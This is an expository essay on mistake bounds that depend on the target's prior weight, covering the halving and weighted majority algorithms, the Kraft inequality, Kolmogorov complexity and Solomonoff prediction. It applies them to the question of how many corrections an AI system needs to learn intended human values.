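# Mistake bounds that depend on the prior weight of the target, and what they say about correcting an AI towards human values

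## Learning from corrections, and the link between prior weight and description length

In machine learning, a mistake bound is an upper limit on the total number of errors a learner can make, whatever data it sees and in whatever order. One family of these bounds depends on how much belief the learner gave the correct answer before seeing any data, not on how many wrong answers it also considered. If the correct answer started with a share w of the learner's belief, the bound is about log₂(1/w), so halving w adds one mistake to the bound.

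These bounds bear on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers correct a model by training it on cases it got wrong, and they would like to know how many corrections that will take. Many learners give more prior weight to rules with shorter descriptions, so if the intended behaviour has a short description, a bound of this kind guarantees that few corrections suffice. Human values seem to have a long description, which would make the bound large. But the bound is only an upper limit, so the number of corrections actually needed could still be small.

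### The online protocol

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) set out the standard form of the problem as a sequence of trials. In each trial the learner receives an input, predicts 0 or 1, and then finds out whether the prediction was right. There is no training phase beforehand, and the only score is the total number of mistakes. A hypothesis is a rule that gives a prediction for every input, and the target is the hypothesis that agrees with the feedback.

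The feedback has to be restricted somehow, because otherwise whoever supplies it could contradict every prediction and no learner could do well, as Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in *Online Learning*. The usual restriction is that the feedback always agrees with one hypothesis from a class that the learner knows in advance. The inputs need no restriction, and an adversary may choose them and their order. This makes the guarantees strong, but the bound doesn't show when the mistakes will come. A single familiar input could turn up a million times before the first unfamiliar one.

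Repeated correction of an AI system fits this protocol reasonably well. The input is a request or a situation, the prediction is what the system does, and the feedback comes from the people overseeing it. The hypotheses are candidate rules for how to behave. Real behaviour is richer than a choice between 0 and 1, but one can break it into such choices. In *Low-stakes alignment*, an essay on the case where no single decision matters much, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but that it eventually adapts if its developers keep retraining it on the new data, and the total loss while it adapts is small. He likens this to a regret bound in online learning, which limits the learner's loss beyond that of the best fixed hypothesis, and adds that one usually cannot prove much of interest for neural networks.

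The comparison is imperfect because a mistake in the protocol is a disagreement with the feedback, while the intended behaviour is what the people giving the feedback want. If they approve of things they would reject on a closer look, their feedback defines a different rule as the target.

### The halving algorithm

The halving algorithm is the simplest learner with a good mistake bound. It keeps a list of every hypothesis that has agreed with all the feedback so far. For each new input, it predicts whatever most hypotheses on the list predict. Once the feedback arrives, it removes every hypothesis that was wrong.

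Littlestone proves the bound by counting how many of the class's |H| hypotheses remain after each mistake. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining hypotheses voted for the wrong answer and are removed. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M hypotheses remain. The target is always right, so it is never removed, and at least one hypothesis remains. Hence 2^M can be no larger than |H|, and M is at most log₂|H|. The argument needs feedback without errors, since one wrong label would remove the target.

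If a class has 1,024 hypotheses, the first mistake leaves at most 512 of them, the second at most 256, and the tenth only the target. The learner therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, however many trials there are. Doubling the class to 2,048 hypotheses would raise the limit to 11.

How many mistakes actually happen depends on the structure of the class, and three cases with 1,024 hypotheses show how much:

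- Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, and each hypothesis answers 1 on a single input of its own and 0 on all the others. Littlestone used this class to show that the bound can be loose. The majority answers 0 nearly everywhere, and the first mistake identifies the target, so the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake.
- Keep the same class but change the learner. Let it follow any one hypothesis that still fits the feedback, with no vote. An adversary can now present the one input on which the current favourite answers 1, declare the answer to be 0, and repeat. Each mistake eliminates a single hypothesis, and the total can reach 1,023, which is the worst case that Sutherland and Hu derive for such a learner.
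- Suppose instead that there are only ten inputs and the class contains all 2^10 ways of labelling them. The label of one input carries no information about the next, so an adversary can contradict any learner ten times.

Only the last case shows that a learner must make many mistakes, and it relies on a separate argument about what an adversary can force. Littlestone worked out that argument in general. It uses a branching tree of inputs in which, at every branch, each answer fits some surviving hypothesis. The depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind is exactly the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case. That depth is never more than log₂|H| and can be far less. An upper bound of 10 mistakes is therefore compatible with a true worst case of 1, and the same gap will matter when the numbers are much bigger.

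### Sixteen billion mistakes

The halving proof uses nothing about the hypotheses except how many there are, so it covers neural networks too, provided that their parameters have finite precision. A network with a billion parameters at 16 bits each has 2^(16,000,000,000) possible settings. The bound is the base-2 logarithm of that number: 16 billion mistakes. A developer who issued one correction every second would need about 500 years to reach it. As a guarantee it is correct and useless. (Nobody could run the algorithm on such a class anyway, since it would have to poll every setting.)

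Networks with many parameters are not necessarily slow to correct. Different settings of the parameters can compute the same function, and many trained networks compress well. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that a network's true complexity can be much smaller than a naive count of its parameters suggests. For example, one short sentence can describe a billion parameters that are all set to zero.

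There are real lower limits for networks, but they come from a different kind of proof. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies networks whose units output only a sign. It proves that for some networks and input sequences, every learner makes a number of mistakes exponential in the input dimension. Removing the dependence on dimension required further restrictions on the target, such as having its output depend on only k directions in the input space. The bound then grows exponentially in k, which may be far smaller than the full dimension. So even here, what mattered was which target the learner faced rather than the size of the class.

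The proposed remedy replaces the size of the class in the bound with the prior weight of the target. A hypothesis's prior weight, w, is the share of belief that the learner gives it before any feedback, and the weights of all the hypotheses sum to at most 1. If |H| hypotheses share the belief equally, each has w = 1/|H|, and log₂(1/w) is just log₂|H| again. When the weights are unequal, log₂(1/w) varies between hypotheses. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, showed that the number of mistakes a weighted vote makes then depends on the target's starting weight. If one particular setting of the billion-parameter network has a weight of 2^(−1000) and turns out to be the target, the bound drops from 16 billion to 1,000, even though every other setting remains in the class. Because the weights share a fixed total, a better bound for some hypotheses means a worse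 one for the rest.

A similar bound holds for learning from random samples. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the usual point that enlarging a class a million times adds only about 20 to the base-2 logarithm of its size. They then use the description length of the individual rule instead of the size of the class. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, where L is the length of the true rule in bits. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ of one per cent, this bound is about 0.7 per cent. The guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the examples, whereas a mistake bound holds for any sequence of inputs.

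### From prior weights to code words

Yang and colleagues could use description lengths where Littlestone and Warmuth used weights because the two are the same quantity on different scales. A target with prior weight w can be given a binary code about log₂(1/w) bits long, so a larger weight means a shorter description.

A code assigns each hypothesis a string of 0s and 1s, called its code word. The code is prefix-free if no code word is the beginning of another. Peter Grünwald gives an example in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. The code words 0, 10 and 11 are prefix-free. The code words 0, 10 and 01 are not, because 0 begins 01, so the string 010 could be 0 followed by 10 or 01 followed by 0. With a prefix-free code, the reader can always tell where one code word ends and the next begins without separators.

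Short code words are scarce, and the Kraft inequality states exactly how scarce. A prefix-free code with word lengths L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on exists if and only if

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + 2^(−L₃) + … ≤ 1.

Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) prove this by treating each code word as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The fractions that begin with a given word of length L fill an interval of length 2^(−L). If no code word is the beginning of another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a set of word lengths satisfies the inequality, we can place intervals of the corresponding sizes side by side starting from 0, longest first, and each interval yields a code word.

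The terms of that sum behave just like prior weights: they are positive and total at most 1. A code word of length L therefore corresponds to a weight of 2^(−L), and a weight w to a code word of about log₂(1/w) bits. Four hypotheses are enough to show it:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight w | log₂(1/w) | Code word | Its interval | Code word if all weights were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 00 |
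| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 01 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 | 3/4 to 7/8 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 | 7/8 to 1 | 11 |

With equal weights every hypothesis takes two bits, and the halving bound for the class is two mistakes. The unequal weights shorten A's description by one bit and lengthen those of C and D by one bit each. Most weights don't give a whole number of bits. A weight of 0.3 gives 1.74 bits, which must be rounded up to 2 for a real code word. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so theorists usually ignore it and allow fractional lengths.

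Under any prior, the weights sum to at most 1. A hypothesis with a description of k bits or fewer has a weight of at least 2^(−k), so at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions that short. In the class of 1,024 hypotheses, at most 16 can have descriptions of four bits or fewer. A learner can therefore give high prior weight to only a few of the rules in a large class.

So far, a rule with a short code word need not be simple. The letters in the table could stand for any rules, and a designer who put half the prior weight on a very complicated rule would give it a one-bit description. To say that a learner favours simplicity, we need a description language that nobody designed to give a particular rule a short description.

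### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard candidate is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can simulate any other computer from a description of it. For a hypothesis, the program has to compute the hypothesis's prediction for any input. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. The first is all 9s and has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The second is random and has much higher complexity, because the shortest program for it has to contain more or less the whole number.

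K is defined here so that no valid program is the beginning of another. The programs therefore form a prefix-free code, and by the Kraft inequality the weights 2^(−K) sum to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior over hypotheses. Every computable rule gets some weight, and simpler rules get more. K itself is not computable. Any program that produces the object gives an upper bound on K, but confirming that no shorter one exists would require knowing which of the shorter programs halt, and no general method can decide that.

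Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant that depends on the two machines and not on the rule. If a rule has a short program for machine V, machine U can run that program with an interpreter for V placed in front of it. This lengthens the description by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every rule. The constant can still be large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, somebody could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. How that freedom affects guarantees about prediction is a separate question.

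If each hypothesis has prior weight w = 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description, a mistake bound of log₂(1/w) equals K for the target. Rathmanner and Hutter interpret their own version of this result to mean that learning is quick when the truth is simple and slower when it is complex. If an AI's intended behaviour has a short description, corrections should therefore teach it that behaviour within a number of mistakes close to the description's length, even if the system could have adopted billions of other behaviours. But human values may have no short description, and a learner that prefers short descriptions may keep settling on something simpler that fits the feedback so far. Yang and colleagues describe language models that pick up a shortcut in this way, although the true rule was available to them. The bound is only an upper limit, however, and the actual number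 of mistakes can be far lower, as with the 1,024 hypotheses that led to a single mistake. It remains unclear whether a preference for short descriptions lets an AI learn intended behaviour from few corrections or means that it needs many to learn complex human values.

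## Weighted majority voting with unequal starting weights

The halving algorithm gives every surviving hypothesis an equal vote and drops a hypothesis after one disagreement with the feedback. In Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, hypotheses can start with different weights, and an error reduces a hypothesis's weight without necessarily removing the hypothesis.

### The algorithm and its bound

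Before the first round, the learner gives each hypothesis i a positive weight w_i and fixes a number β that is at least 0 and less than 1. Each round then runs as follows:

1. An input arrives. The learner adds up the weights of the hypotheses that predict 0, giving a total q₀, and of those that predict 1, giving q₁.
2. It predicts the answer with the larger total. If the totals are equal, it may predict either.
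3. The feedback arrives. If the prediction was right, the weights stay as they are.
4. If the prediction was wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that was also wrong by β.

With β = 0, one such error permanently removes a hypothesis, and if the starting weights are equal, the method is the halving algorithm. With β = 1/2, each such error halves the hypothesis's weight, so the hypothesis can regain influence as others make errors.

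The proof of the bound follows the total weight. Suppose the learner predicts 0 and the feedback is 1. Then q₀ was at least as large as q₁, and the new total is βq₀ + q₁. At least half of the old weight has shrunk by the factor β, so the new total is at most (1 + β)/2 times the old one. If W is the total at the start, then after M mistakes the total is at most W((1 + β)/2)^M. Now take any hypothesis i and let m_i be the number of rounds in which it disagreed with the feedback. Its weight is still at least w_i β^(m_i), and one weight cannot exceed the total:

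w_i β^(m_i) ≤ W ((1 + β)/2)^M.

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives

M ≤ [log(W/w_i) + m_i log(1/β)] / log(2/(1 + β)).

If β = 0, the bound applies only to a hypothesis that never disagrees with the feedback, and it becomes log₂(W/w_i), or log₂(1/w_i) when the weights sum to 1. The inequality holds for every hypothesis in the pool, so the learner's mistakes can't exceed the smallest of these bounds.

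The table gives the bound for three possible weights of the target in a pool of 2^20 hypotheses (a little over a million) whose weights sum to 1. The bounds are rounded down because mistakes come in whole numbers.

| Prior weight of the target | β = 0, no wrong labels | β = 1/2, no wrong labels | β = 1/2, ten wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5) | 5 | 12 | 36 |
| 2^(−20) (all weights equal) | 20 | 48 | 72 |
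| 2^(−60) | 60 | 144 | 168 |

A designer can favour one hypothesis with little effect on the bounds for the others. If the designer raises a single weight from 2^(−20) to 2^(−5) and takes the difference evenly from the rest, the weight of every other hypothesis falls by less than a twentieth of a bit, and with β = 0 its bound is still 20. Favouring many has a larger effect, since sixteen hypotheses at 2^(−5) use up half of the total weight and add one mistake to the bound for every other hypothesis, and thirty-two would leave no weight for the others. In the bottom row, the designer guessed badly, and a target with weight 2^(−60) has a bound three times as large as it would have with equal weights.

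### Wrong labels and targets that are only roughly right

The count m_i includes every disagreement between hypothesis i and the feedback, whatever the cause. An overseer may have clicked the wrong button, or the pool may contain no exactly correct hypothesis, in which case even the best one disagrees with some accurate labels. The halving algorithm fails in both cases because it eventually removes every hypothesis and has nothing left to predict with.

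Because the bound holds for all hypotheses at once, a simple hypothesis that makes a few mistakes can give a better guarantee than a complicated one that makes none. With β = 1/2, a 5-bit hypothesis that errs ten times limits the learner to 36 mistakes, while an exact 20-bit hypothesis limits it to 48. The two limits are equal when the simple hypothesis has made fifteen errors, and after that the exact hypothesis gives the lower limit.

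The choice of β determines how much description length and noise each add to the bound. At β = 1/2, each bit of description and each wrong label adds about 2.4 mistakes. At β = 0.9, a wrong label adds only 2.05, but a bit adds 13.5. The larger β therefore gives a lower bound only when there are many wrong labels. For a 20-bit target with 1,000 wrong labels, it lowers the bound from 2,457 to 2,324.

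In the worst case, each wrong label adds at least two mistakes for any deterministic learner. Littlestone and Warmuth prove this with an adversary who first forces mistakes without using wrong labels, stopping while two hypotheses that disagree on some input still fit the feedback. If η wrong labels are allowed, the adversary then presents that input 2η + 1 times and contradicts the learner every time, which forces 2η + 1 more mistakes. One of the two hypotheses agrees with most of these labels and disagrees with at most η, so it can be the target.

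*On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1996) shows that noise can also be counted in bits. Suppose the best hypothesis will err at most k times in the next ℓ rounds, and k is known in advance. The learner can replace each hypothesis with a set of variants, each of which reverses the original's answers in a different selection of up to k rounds. One variant of the target then fits all the feedback, including the wrong labels, so the halving algorithm works again. The variants enlarge the pool, so the mistake bound becomes the logarithm of the original pool's size plus the logarithm of the number of possible selections. The second term is roughly the number of bits needed to list the rounds with wrong labels, so wrong labels affect the bound as a longer description of the target would.

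A refined version, called binomial weighting, uses only the rounds in which the learner errs, so it does not require ℓ, though it does require k in advance. For 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses and ten wrong labels, its mistake bound is 55. The bound for weighted majority is 72 with β = 1/2 and 58 with β = 0.2, which is close to the best setting for this case.

More recent work replaces the size of the pool in these results with the Littlestone dimension, d, which is the depth of Littlestone's tree of inputs. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that with k wrong labels, the best deterministic learner makes about 2k mistakes plus terms of order d and √(kd), and that the 2k term falls to k if the learner may randomise.

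People also change their minds about what they want, which changes the target partway through. Under the basic algorithm, the new target may have a tiny weight because it disagreed with the old feedback many times. Littlestone and Warmuth handle this with a variant, WML, that stops shrinking a weight once it falls below a small fixed fraction of the average. With 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, β = 1/2 and a floor at one per cent of the average, the bound is about 68 mistakes for each stretch of feedback with a consistent target. This bound again depends on the size of the pool, because the next target may be any hypothesis whose weight has fallen to the floor.

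### Hypotheses that behave alike

The proof compared the total weight with the weight of one hypothesis, but it also works for a group of hypotheses. If they all agree with the feedback, the total can never fall below their combined weight, and with β = 0 the bound becomes log₂(1/w), where w is the group's combined weight. Suppose 4,096 of the 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses are different ways of writing the same rule, and that rule agrees with the feedback. Their combined weight is 2^(−8), so the bound falls from 20 to 8.

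The members of the group can be different rules, as long as they all agree with the feedback on the inputs that occur. Littlestone and Warmuth also allow for errors. If k of n equally weighted hypotheses err at most m times each, the log n in the bound becomes log(n/k).

For the billion-parameter network, size alone gave a bound of 16 billion mistakes. But if one setting in every 2^1000 computes the target function, those settings have a combined weight of 2^(−1000), and the bound is 1,000 even if all settings start with equal weight. The bound depends on the fraction of settings that compute the target, which is hard to measure for a real network and a real target. The same pooling applies to programs. A rule's shortest program gives one bound, and every longer program for the same rule adds weight, which can only lower the bound.

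### Infinite pools

A learner that considers every possible program has infinitely many hypotheses, so equal weights are impossible. It can still number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give hypothesis i the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). Each weight equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so nearly everything cancels in the sum, leaving exactly 1. With β = 0, the bound for hypothesis i is log₂(i(i + 1)), or about 2 log₂ i. For the millionth hypothesis, the bound is 39 mistakes.

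No computer can add up infinitely many votes, so Littlestone and Warmuth designed a variant, WMI2, that consults only the first l hypotheses. After each mistake it increases l until the combined weight of the remaining hypotheses is too small to invalidate the proof. The same margin of safety lets it use rounded weights. With β = 0, these changes add only one mistake to the bound, but the number of hypotheses consulted can grow very quickly. With weights 1/(i(i + 1)), it is 3 at the start, 270,335 after ten mistakes and almost a billion after twenty. Weights of 2^(−i) would keep it at 19 after ten mistakes, but the bound for the millionth hypothesis would be about a million mistakes.

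The method goes back to *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (Barzdiņš and Freivald, 1972), which gives a sharper bound of log₂ i + log₂ log₂ i, plus smaller terms. For the millionth hypothesis, the two main terms come to about 24. A bound of log₂ i alone would need weights proportional to 1/i, which add up to infinity. The log₂ log₂ i term comes from making the sum finite. A later survey, *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* by Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, gives a matching lower bound. For some lists of hypotheses, every prediction method makes more than log₂ i + log₂ log₂ i mistakes on infinitely many of them.

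The survey also covers how much computation is needed. Suppose a general method can predict from any list of hypotheses by looking up their values. If it makes at most 2^m lookups after seeing m values, then for some list it makes at least 2 log₂ i mistakes, less a constant, on the i-th hypothesis for infinitely many i. Getting within a constant multiple of log₂ log₂ i of the ideal takes a number of lookups that grows like 2^(2^(cm)) for some constant c. A small mistake bound is therefore no evidence that the learner achieving it is practical to run.

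*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) uses unequal weights over an infinite list of languages. It studies learners that generate strings from an unknown language, and it gives language i a weight of 1/i². If language i is the target, the learner makes at most 3 log₂ i + log₂(π²/6) mistakes. Of the 3 log₂ i, 2 log₂ i comes from the weight. The rest covers the steps before the learner considers language i, since it starts with a short list and doubles the list at each step.

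### More than two possible answers

The bound of log₂(1/w) holds however many answers are possible. In the setting of Barzdiņš and Freivald, the learner predicts the next number in a sequence by choosing the number with the most weight behind it. If the prediction is wrong, the chosen number had at least as much weight as the right one, so removing the hypotheses that were wrong still cuts the total weight by at least half.

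That argument requires the feedback to reveal the right answer, but a user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-down reveals only that the reply was wrong. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) analyses this weaker feedback with k possible answers and η incorrect pieces of feedback. Its mistake bound is of order (k ln k) times the best bound for full feedback without errors, plus kη. This bound is useless if k is the number of possible paragraphs, but a system that chooses among five actions would lose little.

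Developers often do the opposite and show the model a good answer without grading the model's own, though many other answers may have been just as good. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a weighted vote can handle this too. Each hypothesis specifies which answers are acceptable for each input, and the learner gives the answer with the greatest total weight of hypotheses accepting it. After seeing the demonstration, the learner removes every hypothesis that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of every remaining hypothesis that rejects the learner's own answer.

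The total weight cannot grow under this rule. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the removals take away at least as much weight as the doublings add. Whenever the learner's answer was in fact unacceptable, the target's weight doubles. It can double at most log₂(1/w) times before it would exceed the total, which limits the number of unacceptable answers, even though nobody ever tells the learner which ones they were. (The published theorem is for equal weights and gives log₂ of the pool's size, but the argument works for any starting weights.)

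### One hypothesis drawn at random

A weighted vote can differ from every hypothesis in the pool. This happens in *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026), where the hypotheses are rankings. For example, if the pool contains three equally weighted rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority's pairwise answers form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

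A learner can instead follow one hypothesis at a time and keep the logarithm, provided that it chooses the hypothesis at random. In the randomised version of weighted majority, the learner draws a hypothesis in each round with probability proportional to its current weight and gives that hypothesis's answer. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that its expected number of mistakes is at most

[ln(W/w_i) + m_i ln(1/β)] / (1 − β).

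If β = 0, the weights sum to 1, and the target never disagrees with the feedback, this bound is ln(1/w), or about 0.69 times log₂(1/w). The expected number of mistakes is then at most 3.5 for the 5-bit target, 13.9 for the 20-bit target and 41.6 for the 60-bit target.

To prove the bound in this case, let p be the share of the current weight held by hypotheses that are wrong in a given round. The learner draws in proportion to weight, so p is also its chance of making a mistake. It then removes the wrong hypotheses, whether or not it drew one of them, which multiplies the total weight by 1 − p. For any p between 0 and 1, p is at most ln(1/(1 − p)). Summing this inequality over all rounds shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(starting total / final total). The starting total is 1 and the final total is at least w, so the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(1/w).

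The actual number of mistakes can exceed the expected number, but rarely by much if the draws are independent of each other and of the whole sequence of inputs and labels. For the 20-bit target, the probability of 28 or more mistakes is below one per cent. Randomness also helps with noise, because as β approaches 1, the number of extra mistakes per wrong label approaches one, whereas a deterministic learner has to make two.

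The learner doesn't have to draw a new hypothesis every round. It can keep one until the feedback refutes it, then draw again from those that remain. Freivalds and colleagues describe a 1975 result by Podnieks that the expected number of changes with this method is also at most ln(1/w). With suitable weights over an infinite list, this bound is about ln i when hypothesis i is the target.

However, the proof for random draws requires that the inputs not depend on the current draw. An adversary who knew which hypothesis the learner was following could look for inputs on which only that hypothesis was wrong, and each mistake would then remove very little weight. The proof therefore does not cover a learner that always follows the hypothesis with the greatest weight, because an adversary can predict its choice.

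### Mistake budgets

Unequal weights let a designer choose which targets get small bounds. Suppose the designer wants the learner to make at most M_i mistakes if hypothesis i is the target, and picks a whole number M_i for each hypothesis. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that the learner can meet all of these budgets if

2^(−M₁) + 2^(−M₂) + … + 2^(−M_n) < 2.

The method gives hypothesis i the starting weight 2^(−M_i) and runs weighted majority with β = 0. If hypothesis i is the target, the number of mistakes is at most log₂(W / 2^(−M_i)), where W is the total starting weight. Since W < 2, this bound is less than M_i + 1, and because the number of mistakes is a whole number, it is at most M_i. Apart from the 2 on the right, the condition W < 2 is the Kraft inequality for code words, with mistakes in place of bits.

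No deterministic learner can do better on a pool that is shattered by its domain, the set of possible inputs. A domain shatters a pool if, for every way of assigning a 0 or a 1 to each hypothesis, some input produces exactly those outputs. Three hypotheses have eight possible patterns of outputs, so shattering them takes at least eight inputs. In Littlestone and Warmuth's example, the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and hypothesis i outputs the i-th digit.

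To see why the budgets cannot be improved for such a pool, suppose some learner meets budgets whose sum is 2 or more. An adversary gives each hypothesis the fixed weight 2^(−M_i), so every weight is at most 1.

- The adversary lines up the weights from largest to smallest and adds them until the sum is exactly 1. The running sum cannot jump over 1, because all the weights are powers of 1/2 and it is always a multiple of the next one. This splits the pool into a group with weight 1 and a remainder with weight at least 1.
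- Because the domain shatters the pool, there is an input on which the first group answers 0 and the remainder answers 1. The adversary presents it and declares the learner's prediction wrong. The surviving hypotheses still have a combined weight of at least 1.
- If a survivor has weight 1, its budget is 0 and the learner has already made a mistake, so the learner has broken that budget. Otherwise every surviving weight is at most 1/2, and the adversary repeats the split with 1/2 in place of 1, then with 1/4, and so on.

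Every round removes at least one hypothesis, so the process must stop. It can stop only when the learner has exceeded the budget of a hypothesis that still fits all the feedback, so no learner can meet budgets that sum to 2 or more.

In a shattered pool, therefore, at most 2,047 targets can have a budget of 10 mistakes or fewer. Each of them contributes at least 2^(−10) to the sum, which must stay below 2, so there can't be 2,048 of them. If the pool has 2^20 hypotheses, that is about one target in 512. For each of the rest, some sequence of inputs makes the learner err more than ten times. So in a shattered pool, a learner that learns simple targets with few mistakes can be forced to make more mistakes on most of the others.

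Shattering is a demanding condition, though. Shattering N hypotheses takes at least 2^N possible inputs, so for 2^20 hypotheses the inputs must be about a million bits (128 kilobytes) long. Some documents are that long, so size alone does not rule out shattering for a language model. It is harder to meet the requirement that the hypotheses be completely unrelated, so that the outputs of all but one never determine the output of the last. Candidate rules for how an AI should behave do not meet this requirement. For example, two rules that both forbid fraud will agree on many inputs.

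Without shattering, far more targets can have small budgets than the weights alone would suggest. In the earlier example of the 1,024 ways of labelling ten inputs, a learner can answer 0 the first time it sees an input and afterwards repeat the feedback it received for that input. Once all ten inputs have appeared, it has made exactly one mistake for each input the target labels 1. There are 638 labellings with five 1s or fewer, so 638 targets have a budget of 5, compared with a limit of 63 in a shattered pool. The learner still makes ten mistakes if the target labels every input 1.

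### A long description and a single mistake

The gap between the bound and the number of mistakes is widest for functions that are 1 at a single point. With 2^20 of these functions and equal weights, it takes 20 bits to specify the target, so the bound is 20 mistakes. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, on the input where the target is 1. The Littlestone dimension of this class is 1 however many inputs there are.

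There could even be uncountably many inputs, for example one for every real number between 0 and 1. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses, so almost every target would have weight zero, and log₂(1/w) would be infinite. A learner that answers 0 until its first mistake still makes only that one mistake. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, shows that a learner can have a finite mistake bound for each target exactly when the class is a countable union of smaller classes, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. The smaller classes may be uncountable, so a finite bound does not require every target to have a finite description.

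So a long description does not by itself imply many mistakes, but a badly chosen prior can cause them. Suppose the first 59 of the same 2^20 single-point functions have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 2^(−59), the target has weight 2^(−60), and all the others share the remaining 2^(−60). Suppose also that the learner answers 1 when the vote is tied. On the first hypothesis's special input, that hypothesis has half the weight and predicts 1, so the vote is tied. The learner answers 1, and the feedback is 0. The second hypothesis now has half of the remaining weight, and the same thing happens on its special input. The learner makes 59 mistakes this way, and the bound is 60.

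The class and the target are the same as before, and equal weights would have led to one mistake. The extra 58 mistakes come from the prior, which gave a series of wrong hypotheses more weight than the target, arranged so that refuting one did not refute the next. To show that a simplicity bias makes complex values take many corrections to teach, one would have to show that the simpler rules each need their own correction, which a large value of log₂(1/w) does not establish.

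A learner that makes few mistakes has not necessarily found the target. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which a learner makes at most one mistake, but no fixed amount of data is enough to identify the target. Similarly, with the single-point functions, the learner can answer a million questions correctly before the special input appears, without the feedback showing which of the remaining hypotheses is the target.

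## Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error

Weighted majority voting leaves the designer to choose the pool of hypotheses and their weights. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose pool contains every pattern a computer could generate, with more weight on patterns that have shorter programs. In 1978 he proved that this predictor's total error is at most proportional to the Kolmogorov complexity K of whatever generates the data, even if the data are partly random.

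### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each bit before it arrives. Each candidate is a source μ, which gives every finite string x a probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A deterministic source gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence and corresponds to a hypothesis that settles every prediction. Other sources leave some bits to chance, such as a labelling rule that errs at random in ten per cent of cases. A source is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any precision.

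The universal mixture, ξ, averages all computable sources:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

The sum runs over every computable source ν, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Given the bits x so far, the mixture assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1. A source that assigned x a low probability adds little to ξ(x1) or ξ(x), so it has little influence on the next prediction.

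Solomonoff also used a second definition, the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when the bits of its program are chosen by coin flips. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so strings with short programs are more probable. Hutter (2000) notes in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

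No program can list all the computable sources and nothing else, so Leonid Levin enlarged the pool to include programs that may stop producing output partway. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can then add up to less than 1. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter rescales the mixture's predictions so that they add up to 1. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so the proofs below still work.

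### Sequences without randomness

Suppose the source is deterministic and its shortest program has K bits. The predictor always guesses the bit to which the mixture gives more probability. Three steps then limit its errors:

1. If a guess is wrong, the bit that actually came had a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore cuts the mixture's probability for the data by at least half, and after M errors that probability is at most 2^(−M).
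2. The true source gives the data probability 1 and has weight 2^(−K), so the mixture's probability for the data never falls below 2^(−K).
3. Hence 2^(−M) ≥ 2^(−K), and M is at most K.

This is the halving argument again, with w = 2^(−K). The predictor makes at most 1,000 errors on a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, even if the sequence never ends. If the predictor instead guesses at random according to the mixture's probabilities, its expected number of errors is at most K ln 2, or about 693 here. This second bound follows from an inequality in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007).

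For some targets the bound is nearly exact. For any predictor, there is a sequence whose first n bits all contradict its predictions and whose remaining bits are 0. A program for this sequence can list the n bits and mark where the list ends, using little more than n bits in total. So for every n, the predictor makes n errors on some target with a description of about n bits.

Other targets with equally long descriptions cause hardly any errors. Chernov and colleagues analyse a sequence of l zeros followed by endless ones. If l is a typical thousand-digit binary number, the sequence has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Yet the mixture soon predicts zeros, makes errors at the switch, and soon predicts ones. The number of errors stays below a constant that doesn't depend on l.

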